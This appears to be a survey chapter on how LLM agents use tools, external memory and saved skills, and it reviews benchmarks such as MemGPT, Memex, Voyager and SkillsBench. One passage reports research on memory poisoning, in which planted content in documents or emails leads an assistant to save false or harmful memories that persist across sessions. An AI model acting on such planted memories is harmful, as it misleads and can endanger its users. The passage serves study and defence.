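To store facts in its parameters, a language model needs a number of parameters proportional to the number of facts. In one experiment, each person has a birthplace (7 possible values), a birth date (16,800), an address (213) and an occupation (100). Adding the base-2 logarithms of these counts gives about 31.2 bits per person. Other researchers estimate that language models store about 2 bits per parameter in practice. At that rate, storing these facts for a million people would take about 15.6 million parameters.

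To answer a question using a database, the model has to recognise the attribute in the question, copy the name into a query and copy the returned value into its answer. These steps are the same whether the database covers a hundred people or a hundred million. Houliston and colleagues construct a transformer with at most eight layers that can perform them, and its size depends on the number of attributes but not on the number of names or values. The data still has to be stored, but it is on a disk, where storage is cheap, and one model can use any database with the same format.

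The proof assumes that questions follow a fixed template, that they fit in the context window and that the database always returns the right value. It also shows only that suitable weights exist, so training might fail to find them. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers from scratch, with between 2,000 and 600,000 parameters, and recorded the smallest that could recall at least 95% of the facts. Without a database, the required size rose by about eight parameters per fact, but with one it levelled off at around 1,000 facts. With fewer facts than that, the models with a database memorised much of what they had seen and did badly on new databases. With more, they learned to write queries and stayed accurate on new databases.

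Houliston and colleagues then taught up to 50,000 invented facts to existing models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. Memorising the facts lowered the models' scores on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. Scores fell most when small models had to memorise many facts. Learning to query a database left scores almost unchanged, and took fewer than 20 training steps once there were enough facts to make lookup worthwhile.

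The lower bound is a worst case, because real facts are related. When the researchers gave members of a family the same address and occupation more often, the models needed fewer parameters to store the same number of facts. Memorised facts are also faster to use, since the model can answer without calling outside software. The experiments tested only lookup in a tidy database. Finding the right passage in millions of loosely written documents is harder, and the proof doesn't cover it.

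### Crowded windows and similar tools

Scripts keep results out of the context window, but a harness normally loads the description of every available tool into the window before work begins. Anthropic describes an agent connected to five common services, including GitHub and Slack. The services offer 58 tools in total, and their descriptions take up about 55,000 tokens, or nearly 1,000 per tool. In one of Anthropic's own systems, the descriptions reached 134,000 tokens. Storing the descriptions between requests (prompt caching) lowers the price, as Anthropic's *Manage tool context* explains, but they still take up the same amount of space in the window.

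The agent may also pick the wrong tool. Anthropic lists this and wrong inputs as the most common failures, especially when tools have similar names, such as "notification-send-user" and "notification-send-channel". Claude's choices get significantly worse at 30 to 50 tools, according to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*. Patel and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they showed models 128 descriptions instead of only the relevant ones. Accuracy fell by 2.3% on average with JSON calls and held steady with code. Most of the added tools came from unrelated fields, though, and a model is unlikely to mistake a currency converter for a calendar. Similarity between tools may matter more than their number, but 31 tasks in each condition are too few to tell.

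Tool search reduces both problems by loading tool descriptions only when they are needed. The harness starts with one search tool and perhaps a few tools that the agent uses constantly. When Claude needs another tool, it searches the names and descriptions of the rest, and the software loads the three to five best matches into the context window. In Anthropic's example, the tokens used before work begins fall from about 77,000 to 8,700. Anthropic calls this an 85% reduction, although its figures imply 89%.

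Anthropic reports that tool search raised accuracy on its internal tests with large sets of tools, from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. The newer model gained much less because it already handled a crowded context window better. Every search adds a step and may miss tools with vague descriptions. Anthropic sees little benefit for agents with fewer than ten tools or agents that use all their tools in every session.

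A model can find the right tool and still call it incorrectly. For example, a schema may define a due date as text without specifying whether to write "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024". Anthropic found that adding sample calls to tool descriptions raised accuracy on complicated inputs from 72% to 90%, though it made the descriptions longer.

### When tools and scripts do harm

A model that uses tools badly can do worse than one without any. Luo, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations*, gave Llama 3 a calculator, a Wikipedia search and a translator, with instructions but no examples. The 8-billion-parameter version solved 66.9% of GSM8K problems by reasoning in text, 64.2% with one round of tool use and 53.1% with several rounds. With tools, the 70-billion-parameter version improved on GSM8K, from 66.0% with its better text-only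 prompt to 75.1%, but fell from 88.8% to 77.7% on trivia questions, many of which it could already answer from memory. The tool-use prompts also required a stricter answer format, which may explain part of the losses. These models date from 2024, before developers trained models so heavily to use tools.

One mistake in code can spoil a whole batch of calls. An agent that gets one of 20 separate JSON calls wrong still has 19 good results, but if it writes all 20 in one script with a syntax error, Python runs none of them. In Patel and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 wrote the two characters "\n" where its scripts needed real line breaks, so any script longer than one line failed. Its accuracy on chains of dependent calls was 98.1% with JSON and 40.4% with code. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini made the same mistake and lost more than 20 points each on the main test. Patel and colleagues describe this as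 a problem of older models, but GPT-5.4-mini came out seven months after GPT-5, which didn't have it. The tests didn't let the models retry, whereas an agent in ordinary use would receive the error message and could correct the script.

A script also has to process results that the model has not seen yet. If a tool's description leaves out what the tool returns, the model has to guess whether the field it needs is called "total", "amount" or "amount_eur". *Beyond Plain MCP* reports that declaring the form of the results changed the success rate of scripts by up to 40 points for some agents and made no such difference for others.

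A script with a mistake in its logic can run to the end and print a plausible answer, which makes the mistake harder to notice than a crash. If some of the 2,000 expense records are in euros and others in dollars, a script that ignores the currency will produce wrong totals for every engineer who travelled abroad, and the model will receive only a short list of names. If the model had read the records itself, it might have detected the problem. The damage is worse when tools can take actions such as sending messages, because a faulty loop can send thousands before the model receives any output. An agent that saves the script for reuse will also repeat the error. With Anthropic's design, each call still passes through the developer's software, which can check or refuse it. A developer can also have the script print a few sample records and the number it skipped, which adds perhaps a hundred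 tokens to the output.

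## Saved files as memory outside the context window

A script can keep 2,000 expense records out of the context window, but it doesn't save what an agent learns while working. Suppose an agent spends a long session working out which of a company's suppliers deliver late. That finding exists only as text in the conversation, so the agent will lose it when the session ends, or sooner, unless it saves it to a file. How much saving notes helps seems to depend largely on whether they replace text in the context window or add to it.

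### Five ways to handle a long history

Isabella He (2026), in *Context engineering*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, gives the example of an agent that compares eight documents about organisms used in research on ageing. Each document is about 41,000 tokens long, for a total of about 329,000. The simplest approach is to leave everything in the context window. This lets the model draw on every word, but the documents do not fit in a window of 200,000 tokens. In a window of a million, they fill about a third of the space, and the harness resends them with every request.

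Compaction replaces the entire history, including the user's messages, the model's replies and the tool results, with a summary. Anthropic's version does this by default once the history reaches 150,000 tokens. Compaction can shrink any kind of history, but the model loses any details the summary leaves out. Repeated summaries lose more details, an effect that Du (2026) calls "summarization drift" in the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*. Du gives the example of an instruction, from the first day of a project, never to call the live database directly. If each summary has an 80% chance of preserving that instruction, the instruction has about a 51% chance of surviving three summaries.

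When the harness clears old tool results, it replaces each one with a short placeholder and leaves the messages, the model's reasoning and the record of the call in place. The agent in the example would still have a record of reading the killifish document and could open it again. Clearing is therefore fairly safe for files, but not for results the agent can't get again, such as a sensor reading from a particular moment. Anthropic's default settings start clearing at 100,000 tokens and keep the three most recent results. Three of these documents total about 123,000 tokens, so a developer working with texts this long would have to keep fewer results.

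Retrieval keeps text in a database outside the window and brings in passages when the agent needs them. In a common design, software converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for passages with similar meanings. It converts the agent's query in the same way and returns the closest matches. The database can hold years of history, but the search may miss the passage that matters. In Du's example, a user asks "Why did that crash?" and the answer is in a log from two sessions earlier, which may have little in common with the wording of the question.

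The model can also write its own files. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, from September 2025, introduced a memory tool that lets Claude create, read, update and delete files in one directory, on storage the developer controls. The agent in the ageing example might save a note that killifish live four to six months. In a later session, it can list the directory, open the file and continue from there. The file takes up no space in the context window until the agent reads it.

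| Method | What it keeps | What it loses | Who decides | Does it survive the session? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window alone | Every token, up to the limit | Anything beyond the limit | The harness, which assembles each request | Only if the developer saves the conversation and sends it again |
| Compaction | A summary of the whole history | Details missing from the summary | The harness sets the moment, and a model writes the summary | Only if the developer saves the summary |
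| Clearing | Messages, reasoning and a record of each call | The contents of old tool results | A rule in the harness | Only if the developer saves the conversation |
| Retrieval | Full passages or extracted facts, in a database | Nothing in storage if it holds full text, but a search can miss it | The developer or a model chooses what to store, and search software ranks it | Yes |
| The model's own files | Whatever the model writes down | Everything else, once it leaves the window | The model, through tool calls | Yes |

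Du also sorts memories by their content, using terms from psychology. Working memory is whatever the window currently holds. Episodic memory records particular events, such as a user correcting a date format on 5 January. Semantic memory holds general facts, such as the user's preference for putting the day before the month, which an agent might save after several such corrections. Most current systems turn events into general facts only when a developer's rule or an explicit prompt triggers this step. Procedural memory consists of saved methods and programs that an agent can reuse.

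Storing and searching text takes processing and time. *Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026) compared ten memory systems, mainly on histories of about 360,000 tokens with 60 questions about each. Sending the whole history with every question would mean processing 360,000 × 60 = 21.6 million tokens. If a search returned ten passages of 1,000 tokens each, the 60 questions would need only 600,000. But some systems first have a language model read the history and extract facts from it, which can increase the processing at that stage by orders of magnitude. This preparation saves processing overall only if the agent asks enough questions later. It also takes time, so an agent that starts its next session too soon must either wait or work with old notes. Many systems never delete anything, so outdated records build up.

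### MemGPT and the operating system

A computer's disk is slower than its main memory but holds much more. With virtual memory, an operating system moves blocks of data between the two so that a program can work with more data than main memory holds. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to language models, with the context window as main memory and an outside database as the disk. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes MemGPT as the foundational work behind this comparison. MemGPT later became a platform called Letta.

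MemGPT divides the context window into three parts. Fixed instructions explain the memory system and its commands. A small block of notes holds key facts, for example about the user, and the model can edit it. The rest is a queue of recent messages, and the harness saves every message to a database. When the prompt reaches a set level, such as 70% of the window, the harness adds a warning so that the model can save anything important. When the window is full, the harness removes some of the messages, perhaps half, and updates a running summary of everything it has removed. The model can still search the database for the original messages. The results arrive a page at a time so one search can't overflow the window.

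The comparison with an operating system fails in one respect, because a language model gets no signal when it needs data from a saved file. An operating system detects when a program needs data that is on the disk and fetches it automatically, whereas the model has to infer from a summary, or from a hint in the question, that something relevant is missing, and then request it.

Packer and colleagues tested MemGPT with questions about earlier conversations, each spanning five sessions. Without MemGPT, GPT-4 received a summary of the sessions and answered 32.1% of the questions correctly. With MemGPT, GPT-4 could search the complete messages and answered 92.5% correctly. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gained much less from the same memory, improving from 38.7% to 66.9%.

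A harder comparison would have put the complete conversation in the context window. Each session had roughly a dozen messages, and elsewhere in the paper Packer and colleagues assume about 50 tokens per message. All five sessions would then total about 3,000 tokens, which fits in the 8,192-token window of the GPT-4 version they used. The test shows that searching the original messages works better than relying on a summary, but it doesn't show that searching works better than having all the messages in the window.

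### Six hundred reports in one window

Memory is easier to justify when the material is too large for any window. Suppose a regional government has 600 bridge inspection reports of 5,000 tokens each and wants an agent to help plan repairs. The reports come to

600 × 5,000 = 3,000,000 tokens.

A window of 200,000 tokens holds 40 of them, with no room left for the question or the reply. Even a window of a million tokens holds only 200. Instead, the agent can read the reports one at a time and save a record of about 50 tokens for each:

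```
B-212 | Mill Lane | steel, 1958 | inspected 2025-04-11 |
condition: poor | defect: corroded bearings | file: 212.txt
```

The 600 records take 600 × 50 = 30,000 tokens, or 15% of the smaller window. The agent can load all of them at once and still have room for up to 30 complete reports.

The agent still has to read all three million tokens once. If it keeps its records in the window during this first reading, the harness resends a growing list with every new report, which adds about nine million tokens over the whole job. If the agent instead writes each record to a file and the harness then removes both the report and the record from the window, the window never needs to hold much more than one report and the instructions.

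The agent can use the records to answer any question about the fields they contain. It can list the steel bridges in poor condition, find the oldest ones, or compare defects by decade of construction, and a short script can do the counting exactly. For some questions, the agent also needs to read one or two of the original files. To explain why the inspector rated bridge 212 as poor, it finds the bridge's record, opens the file named there, and reads 5,000 tokens.

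The records don't help with anything the agent left out. If an ecologist asks which reports mention bats, the agent has to go back to all 600, and a keyword search may miss reports that never use the word. The agent shortened each report a hundredfold before the ecologist asked, so it had no reason to keep that detail. It may also have made mistakes. If it misread the condition in 1% of the reports, six records are wrong, and the repair plan may leave out a dangerous bridge. Each record names its source file, so the agent can check important records against the reports before anyone acts on them.

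### An index inside, the full text outside

The Memex system handles an agent's own history in much the same way. In *MEMEX(RL)*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave an agent two memory tools. One saves selected parts of the history to a database under labels that the model chooses, then replaces the history with a short progress report and a list of the labels. The other retrieves the exact text saved under a given label. To save a long passage without retyping it, the model can quote a few words from the start, middle and end, and software copies everything in between.

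In one example, an agent repairing a mathematics library lists the files, finds a faulty function, reads two excerpts of code and writes a program that reproduces the error. The record of this work takes up about 5,400 tokens. After compression, the context window holds the original task and a summary of about 300 tokens, including six labels with descriptions. One label points to the faulty lines of code, so the agent can retrieve them exactly when it is ready to change them, rather than work from a paraphrase.

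This design can keep the working text short however long the task runs. If the summary has at most s tokens, and the agent reads back at most B passages of at most L tokens at each step, the working text stays within

s + B × L.

With s = 300, B = 3 and L = 1,000, the limit is 3,300 tokens. Wang and colleagues also prove that such an agent can match the best possible agent that sees the full history. But they assume that the summary always points to everything the next decision depends on. Writing such a summary is the difficult part, and the proof gives no method for it.

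MemGPT relied on prompt instructions to get the model to manage its memory, while Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning. A well-chosen label may not help until dozens of steps later, so they gave every stretch of work between two compressions the same final score. The score went up for success at the task and down for letting the context grow too long, repeating earlier tool calls and making malformed requests.

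The researchers trained the model, a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion weights, on ALFWorld, the household text game from the ReAct experiments. They let the agent look around only once and had the harness cut off its summaries at 300 tokens, so that it needed its memory. Training raised the success rate from 24.2% to 85.6% and reduced the peak length of the working context from 16,934 to 9,634 tokens. The trained model compressed its history about three times per task, down from six or seven, and read saved text back six or seven times, up from about once.

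Both success rates come from agents with the same memory tools, so the increase measures the effect of training and doesn't show how an agent without the tools would have done. Some of the increase probably came from learning to play the game better. The change in behaviour is better evidence that the model had learned to use its memory, because after training it retrieved far more and compressed less.

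### Whether a fixed model can run any program

External memory also affects what language models can compute in theory. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, proves that Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model, can simulate any computer program without changes to its weights if it has a memory it can read from and write to.

A language model with no memory outside its context window can receive only a finite number of different inputs, because the window is bounded. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, its behaviour amounts to a finite, though enormous, table. Computer scientists call such a system a finite automaton. No finite automaton can check, for rows of every length, whether a row of opening brackets is followed by the same number of closing brackets, because the count can exceed the automaton's number of states.

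Schuurmans then adds an unlimited outside memory, in which every entry has a name and a value. One entry holds the next prompt. The harness fetches this prompt, fills in any stored values it refers to and sends it to the model. The model's reply assigns new values to some entries, including the one that holds the next prompt. The harness stores these values and starts again. To ensure that the harness isn't doing the real computing, Schuurmans limits it to simple operations that a finite automaton could perform, such as matching patterns in text.

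The last component is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape and can run any program encoded on it. Schuurmans chose a very small one, with 15 states and two symbols, so a table of at most 30 entries describes everything it does. In state A, for example, the machine leaves the current square unchanged and moves right, switching to state B if the square held a 0 and staying in state A if it held a 1. Schuurmans wrote each state's rules as if-then statements in a separate prompt.

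It is then enough to check that the model replies correctly to each of the roughly 30 prompts it can encounter. If each step is always correct, the whole computation is correct, however long it runs. The unlimited memory is an idealisation, but calling an ordinary laptop universal requires the same idealisation.

This result says very little about reliability. The model in the proof receives the same few prompts over and over and always answers them correctly. A working agent receives new text at every step, and its output usually involves some randomness. If each step is correct with probability 0.999, and errors are independent and never corrected, the chance of getting 10,000 steps right is

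0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045,

or about 1 in 22,000. A tiny universal Turing machine can need a very large number of steps even for simple arithmetic, so nobody would run a useful program this way.

Later work suggests that universality isn't a distinctive benefit of external memory either. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) argues that the need for outside text-matching software weakens the earlier result, and that language models can be universal without such additions, although the additions "undoubtedly have practical benefits". In a conference talk, *Language Models and Computation*, Schuurmans (2025) goes further and claims universality "even without pre-training". An untrained model would be useless as an agent, so universality can't be what makes an agent good at its work. An agent's performance depends on how well it chooses what to save and when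 to read it, which only experiments can measure.

### Where memory helped and where it did not

Anthropic tested its memory tool on an internal set of complex search tasks. Clearing old tool results improved performance by 29% over the baseline, and combining clearing with the memory tool improved it by 39%. Adding memory to clearing therefore improved performance by about 8% (1.39 / 1.29 ≈ 1.08). The announcement doesn't include the underlying scores or a result for memory without clearing. In a separate 100-turn web-search test, Anthropic reports that clearing alone reduced token use by 84% and let agents finish work that would otherwise have overflowed the context window.

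Memory is more likely to help with tasks that span several sessions. Du cites MemoryArena, a test in which later sessions depend on what the agent learned in earlier ones. Agents with an active memory completed over 80% of the tasks, compared with roughly 45% for agents that relied only on a long context window.

The strongest evidence against simple forms of memory comes from *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), which tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, with three attempts per task. Each model worked in a plain ReAct loop and in a second harness that added a command for saving notes and inserted those notes into the system message on every turn. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, with partial credit for completed parts of a task.

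The notes improved no model's score on tasks that would take a person at least half an hour. Khanal and colleagues classify six models as worse off and four as unaffected. Kimi K2.5 lost the most, falling from 0.85 to 0.71, followed by Mistral's 24-billion-weight model, which fell from 0.71 to 0.58. The classification isn't entirely consistent, because a drop of 0.03 counts as harm for GLM-4.5 Air and Llama 3.3 70B but as no effect for DeepSeek V3. Unless rounding hides a difference between these three, treating them alike would change the number of models that did worse to either four or seven.

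The systems in these studies all go by the name of memory, but they stored different things and freed up different amounts of space:

| Memory | What it stored | What left the window | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemGPT | Every message, plus notes | Older messages | A summary of the conversations | GPT-4 rose from 32.1% to 92.5% |
| Anthropic's memory tool | Files of notes that the model wrote | Old tool results | Neither memory nor clearing | 39% better, against 29% with clearing alone |
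| Memex | Exact text under labels, plus notes | Everything except the instructions, the task and an indexed summary | The same system before training | Success rose from 24.2% to 85.6% |
| Notes in the ten-model study | Short notes, all resent on every turn | Nothing | The same loop without notes | No model better, six worse by the paper's count |

In the ten-model study, the agent's history was still in the context window, so its notes largely repeated text the model already had. Each task also ran in a single session, so the agent never had to recover anything from an earlier one. Saving the notes took steps, and resending them used tokens. The harness stopped any attempt that exceeded 120,000 input tokens. If this limit counts every resend, 2,000 tokens of notes carried through 30 turns would use half of it. Agents in both harnesses could also read and write ordinary files, so even those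 in the plain loop could save notes if they needed to.

Training may also explain some of the difference. Anthropic had trained Claude on its own tools, including the one for notes, whereas the ten open models had to use an unfamiliar command from its description. Memex's low success rate before training suggests that training can matter a lot. Khanal and colleagues recommend against adding such notes by default for long tasks, which is reasonable for this design and these models. Their claim that memory harnesses "universally hurt" is too broad, since they tested one design and no closed models.

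The most plausible reading of these results is that memory helps when the original text has to leave the context window and helps little or not at all when the text is still there. No single study has tested this directly. A direct test would require running the same models on the same tasks, with and without notes, and with and without clearing the original text from the window.

### Mistakes and false memories that persist

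An error saved in a file comes back every time the agent reads it, whereas one in the context window normally disappears when the session ends. The agent may have saved a wrong conclusion or information that is now outdated, such as a customer's old address. Du points out that one bad entry can affect many later steps, because the agent's decisions determine what it saves next. Correcting the original source doesn't help if the agent reads only its notes.

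Other people can also cause an agent to save something false, because assistants with memory read web pages, emails and shared documents that strangers may have written. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested whether misleading content in a document could lead an assistant to save an invented fact about its user. They then removed the document and started new conversations. Several current models often saved the false memory, though others seldom did. When a later session retrieved the memory, it frequently changed what the assistant said or did, so one document could influence many conversations in which it never appeared.

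Piet, Das and colleagues (2026) found in *Trojan Hippo* that a harmful memory saved by a simulated email assistant could still take effect after 100 harmless sessions. The four defences they tested made these attacks succeed much less often, and almost never in most configurations. The defences also made the assistants less useful, by an amount that varied widely with the task, because restricting what an assistant can save or act on also blocks some legitimate uses.

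The storage format affects how easily someone can find a false note. A user can open a text file, read the notes and delete any that are false. A database of embeddings often has no readable view, so a false entry may go unnoticed. If each note also records its source, as the bridge records do, a developer can trace a suspicious entry to the original document and remove everything else the agent saved from it.

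## Procedures a model saves and reuses

Notes such as the bridge records save what an agent found out. An agent can also save how it did a task, as instructions or a program, and start from that procedure on the next similar task. People can write procedures for agents too. In the best-controlled test so far, the procedures people wrote helped agents a great deal, while the ones agents wrote for themselves made their results worse.

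### Facts, plans, instructions and programs

Suppose an agent writes a monthly report on water use in a group of buildings. In the first month it discovers that meter 7 records litres and all the others record cubic metres. It could save any of the following:

| Saved item | Example | What changes next month | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | "Meter 7 records litres" | The agent doesn't have to discover the unit again | Work out every step of the report |
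| Plan | "Readings downloaded. Next, convert meter 7, then draw the chart" | Very little, because that job is finished | Make a new plan |
| Written instruction | "Each month, download the readings, convert meter 7 and compare the total with last month's" | The agent starts with a known order of steps and a check | Carry out each step |
| Program | A function that converts and adds up the readings in a file | One call replaces several steps | Pick the right function and file, and judge the result |

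A program takes the least computation to reuse but is the least adaptable. If the water company replaces meter 7 with one that records cubic metres, the function will still divide its readings by 1,000, as if they were in litres. A model that follows the written instruction has to process the readings itself, so it may detect the new unit, but it may also make a mistake that the program would not.

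### Voyager's library of functions

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that saved programs while playing Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. The agent used GPT-4 through OpenAI's API, and GPT-4's weights did not change.

GPT-4 proposed a task that suited the agent's situation, such as crafting a stone shovel, and wrote a JavaScript function to do it, using ready-made commands such as "mineBlock" and "craftItem". The harness ran the function in the game and returned any error messages, along with feedback such as "I need: 2 more planks". A second copy of GPT-4 then judged from the agent's state whether it had completed the task. If it had, the harness saved the function. If not, GPT-4 revised the function and the harness ran it again. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moved on to another task.

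The harness stored each function under an embedding of a short description. For a new task, GPT-3.5 suggested how to do it, and the harness used this suggestion and the latest game feedback to find the five functions with the closest descriptions. It put their code in the prompt so that the next function could call them, which meant later functions could do more without being longer.

Wang and colleagues measured the library's effect by running the same agent three times with it and three times without. The library made little difference for wooden and stone tools, which the agent made while the library was still nearly empty. The agent reached an iron tool after an average of 21 rounds of prompting with the library and 29 without. It made a diamond tool in one of the three runs with the library and in none without, but three runs per condition are too few to tell a real difference from luck.

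The researchers then put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four new tasks, with a limit of 50 rounds. The agent succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 of 12 without it. The library therefore hardly changed what the agent could do, but it reduced the average number of rounds from about 30 to 19. With a limit of 25 rounds, the agent would probably have failed most of these tasks without the library.

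### Saved functions that nobody calls

A system that builds a library may also improve for reasons unrelated to the library. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) examined two mathematics systems with reported gains in accuracy. One, LEGO-Prover, writes formal proofs and saves lemmas, which are small proven statements that later proofs can use. It had saved more than 20,000 lemmas, but in the records of its solved problems, exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions. The researchers then gave each problem its own store, so nothing could pass between problems. On a small sample of 12 problems, the system solved only one fewer than it had with a shared store.

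The other system, TroVE, saves Python functions. It successfully reused a saved function three times in 3,201 test questions. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues turned reuse off and kept the number of attempts the same, accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested. They attribute most of the gains in both systems to retrying failed steps and taking majority votes. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), a follow-up study of LEGO-Prover, also found no evidence of direct reuse.

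Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that this was partly because the questions were too varied to share many steps, and standard Python libraries already covered the steps they did share. Minecraft suits a library of saved procedures much better because many of its tools require planks and sticks.

### Agent Skills

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced a format in which people can write procedures for an agent. A skill is a folder with a file named SKILL.md, which begins with a name and a short description. When a session starts, the harness puts only the names and descriptions of the installed skills in the system prompt. If the model judges that a skill fits the task, it reads the rest of the file, which may refer to other files for special cases.

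The folder can also contain programs. Anthropic's skill for PDF documents includes a Python script that lists the fields in a form. Claude can run the script without loading either it or the PDF into the context window. Programmatic tool calling saves context in a similar way.

Loading skills in stages makes it practical to install many of them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *SkillsBench* that the median SKILL.md is about 1,200 tokens long. A hundred skills of that length would take up 120,000 tokens, but their descriptions, at 50 tokens each, take up 5,000. Anthropic made the format an open standard in December 2025, and by the following spring Li and colleagues had counted about two million public skills, including some duplicates. About 60% of those they could download consisted of a single file, so most skills are written instructions with no program attached.

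### Skills from people and skills from models

Li and colleagues tested skills on 87 tasks in fields such as science, finance and software. Most of the tasks would take a specialist more than an hour. The skills had to contain general expertise, without the answers to particular tasks. A script marked each result. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, with three attempts at each task, the average success rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

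One task was to identify which river stations were at risk of flooding. Agents without skills improvised statistical methods and succeeded 1.9% of the time. Agents given a skill that named the US Geological Survey's standard method and the Python functions for it succeeded 68.5% of the time.

For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had the model write its own skills:

| Agent | No skills | Skills from people | Skills from the model |
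|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.5% |

The models' own skills lowered success by 8 to 12 points. In an earlier version of the benchmark, which *SoK* (2026) summarises, they lowered it by only 1.3 points on average, while skills from people raised it by 16.2. The two versions are hard to compare because the benchmark's tasks have changed, along with some of the instructions and skills, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) explains.

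This result is limited evidence about learning from experience. One session of the model was told to write skills for the task without solving it, and a fresh session then attempted the task with those skills. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the model therefore wrote each skill after seeing the task and used it at once. It had no earlier successes to draw on, whereas Voyager saved only functions that had passed a check. In 10 of 12 runs that Li and colleagues inspected, the agent never opened or mentioned the new skills. The clearest success came from a skill that listed the exact faults in the task at hand, and so gave the agent the answers.

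The 16.6-point average gain from skills written by people is probably higher than most users should expect, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and chose skills from the top quarter by quality. *Signal or Noise?* (2026) tested 31 public skills for web development on 1,000 tasks and found that they lowered the share of tasks solved within two attempts by 1.3% to 4.2%, depending on the model, and raised token use by 72% to 394%. In *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026), skills likewise led to more turns and tool calls, though agents also checked their work more.

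### Whether this counts as learning

Wang and colleagues call Voyager a lifelong learning agent, although nobody trained it. For an agent to learn without training, its weights must stay the same, what it saves must improve its later performance, and the improvement must carry over to new tasks.

The model's weights stay the same, so whatever the agent learned is in its files. In the score E(M, T, R, B), only the saved memory R has changed. The agent loses the improvement if the folder is deleted, and another agent can gain it from a copy. AutoGPT, an open-source harness, failed all 12 attempts at Voyager's unseen tasks, but it succeeded in four when Wang and colleagues gave it Voyager's library.

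Evidence that saved procedures improve agents' performance is mixed. In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) used software to turn agents' failures on office tasks into skills, then ran the agents on the same tasks again with those skills. Across 18 comparisons, 553 failures became successes and 324 successes became failures. All 18 showed a net gain, but only three remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. These were all for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on spreadsheets, where the success rate rose from 70.2% to between 81.1% and 82.1%. Each task ran once per condition, so chance accounts for some of the changes in both directions.

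Saving material from past runs can help or hurt an agent, depending on what it saves. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) stored the same runs either as cleaned-up records or as skills distilled from them. Agents succeeded 55.9% of the time with the records, 61.9% with the skills and 59.1% with neither. On one set of command-line tasks, skills from five successful runs raised GPT-5.3-Codex's success rate from 59.4% to 75.5%, but skills from five failed runs lowered it to 51.6%. An agent that can't tell which of its runs succeeded may therefore perform worse as it saves more of them.

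Fewer studies test whether the improvement carries over to new tasks. Tank and Nama's agents repeated the tasks their skills came from, so their gains don't show whether the skills help on other tasks. Voyager's faster work in a new world is direct evidence, though from one game and three runs per task. *Hierarchical Skill Evolution for Coding Agent* (2026) reports that a library built up by an agent and then frozen improved results on two software benchmarks and also helped two other models. *Grounded Skill Synthesis from Code at Scale for Agentic Intelligence* (2026) built its skills before any agent had seen the test tasks, and they improved results in 57 of 72 comparisons. Those skills came from existing code, so the result shows that procedures can carry over, but not that an agent can learn such procedures from its own work.

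Some agents can fairly be said to have learned without training, if the saved files count as part of the agent. The evidence is strongest for programming and for games with many repeated steps. A growing library of saved procedures is not enough to show that an agent has learned.

### Outdated, untested and mismatched procedures

Agents sometimes follow a procedure that doesn't fit. Jiang and colleagues found that agents misapplied or ignored a skill's guidance in 10.0% of runs with skills, in some cases because they relied on assumptions that no longer held. Tank and Nama examined 81 cases in which an agent answered a question about US Treasury documents correctly without skills and incorrectly with them. In 59, the agent read a skill and then used the wrong input, such as the wrong table or definition. In another 14, the agent never opened a skill, and the skill descriptions in the system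 prompt alone seem to have changed its behaviour.

Even a good skill can lead a model away from a better approach. In SkillsBench, 13 of the 87 tasks had lower success rates with human-written skills than without them, often because the skill prescribed a complex method where a simple one would have worked. Li and colleagues suggest that every skill should state when it applies, what resources it is likely to need and what simpler method to fall back on.

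Saved code can spread an error that nobody tested for. In one SkillsBench task, a model wrote a skill that treated a 3D scan's coordinates as millimetres and included a script to convert them. Both later attempts ran the script without checking the units and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000, according to the benchmark's marking script. The benchmark's maintainers later decided to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the answer may have been defensible. Voyager's tests are only as reliable as its judge, which sometimes failed to recognise a success. If the judge mistook a failure for a success, a broken function would enter the library. Skills from strangers may also contain harmful code, and Anthropic advises users to read any skill from a less trusted source before installing it.

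Larger libraries make it harder to find the right skill, particularly when many are similar. Jiang and colleagues used search software to choose skills by their descriptions. With 100 skills to choose from, its first choice was right 84.1% of the time when the others were random and 53.4% when they were similar. When agents had the whole library available during tasks, the intended skills made up 29.6% of those they used from a library of five, but only 3.3% from a library of 100. Their success rate changed little, from 36.4% to 39.3%. Agents often opened the right skill along with many others, and a related skill sometimes helped too, so picking the wrong skill does less harm than one would expect from the selection figures.

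## Control of a screen, mouse and keyboard

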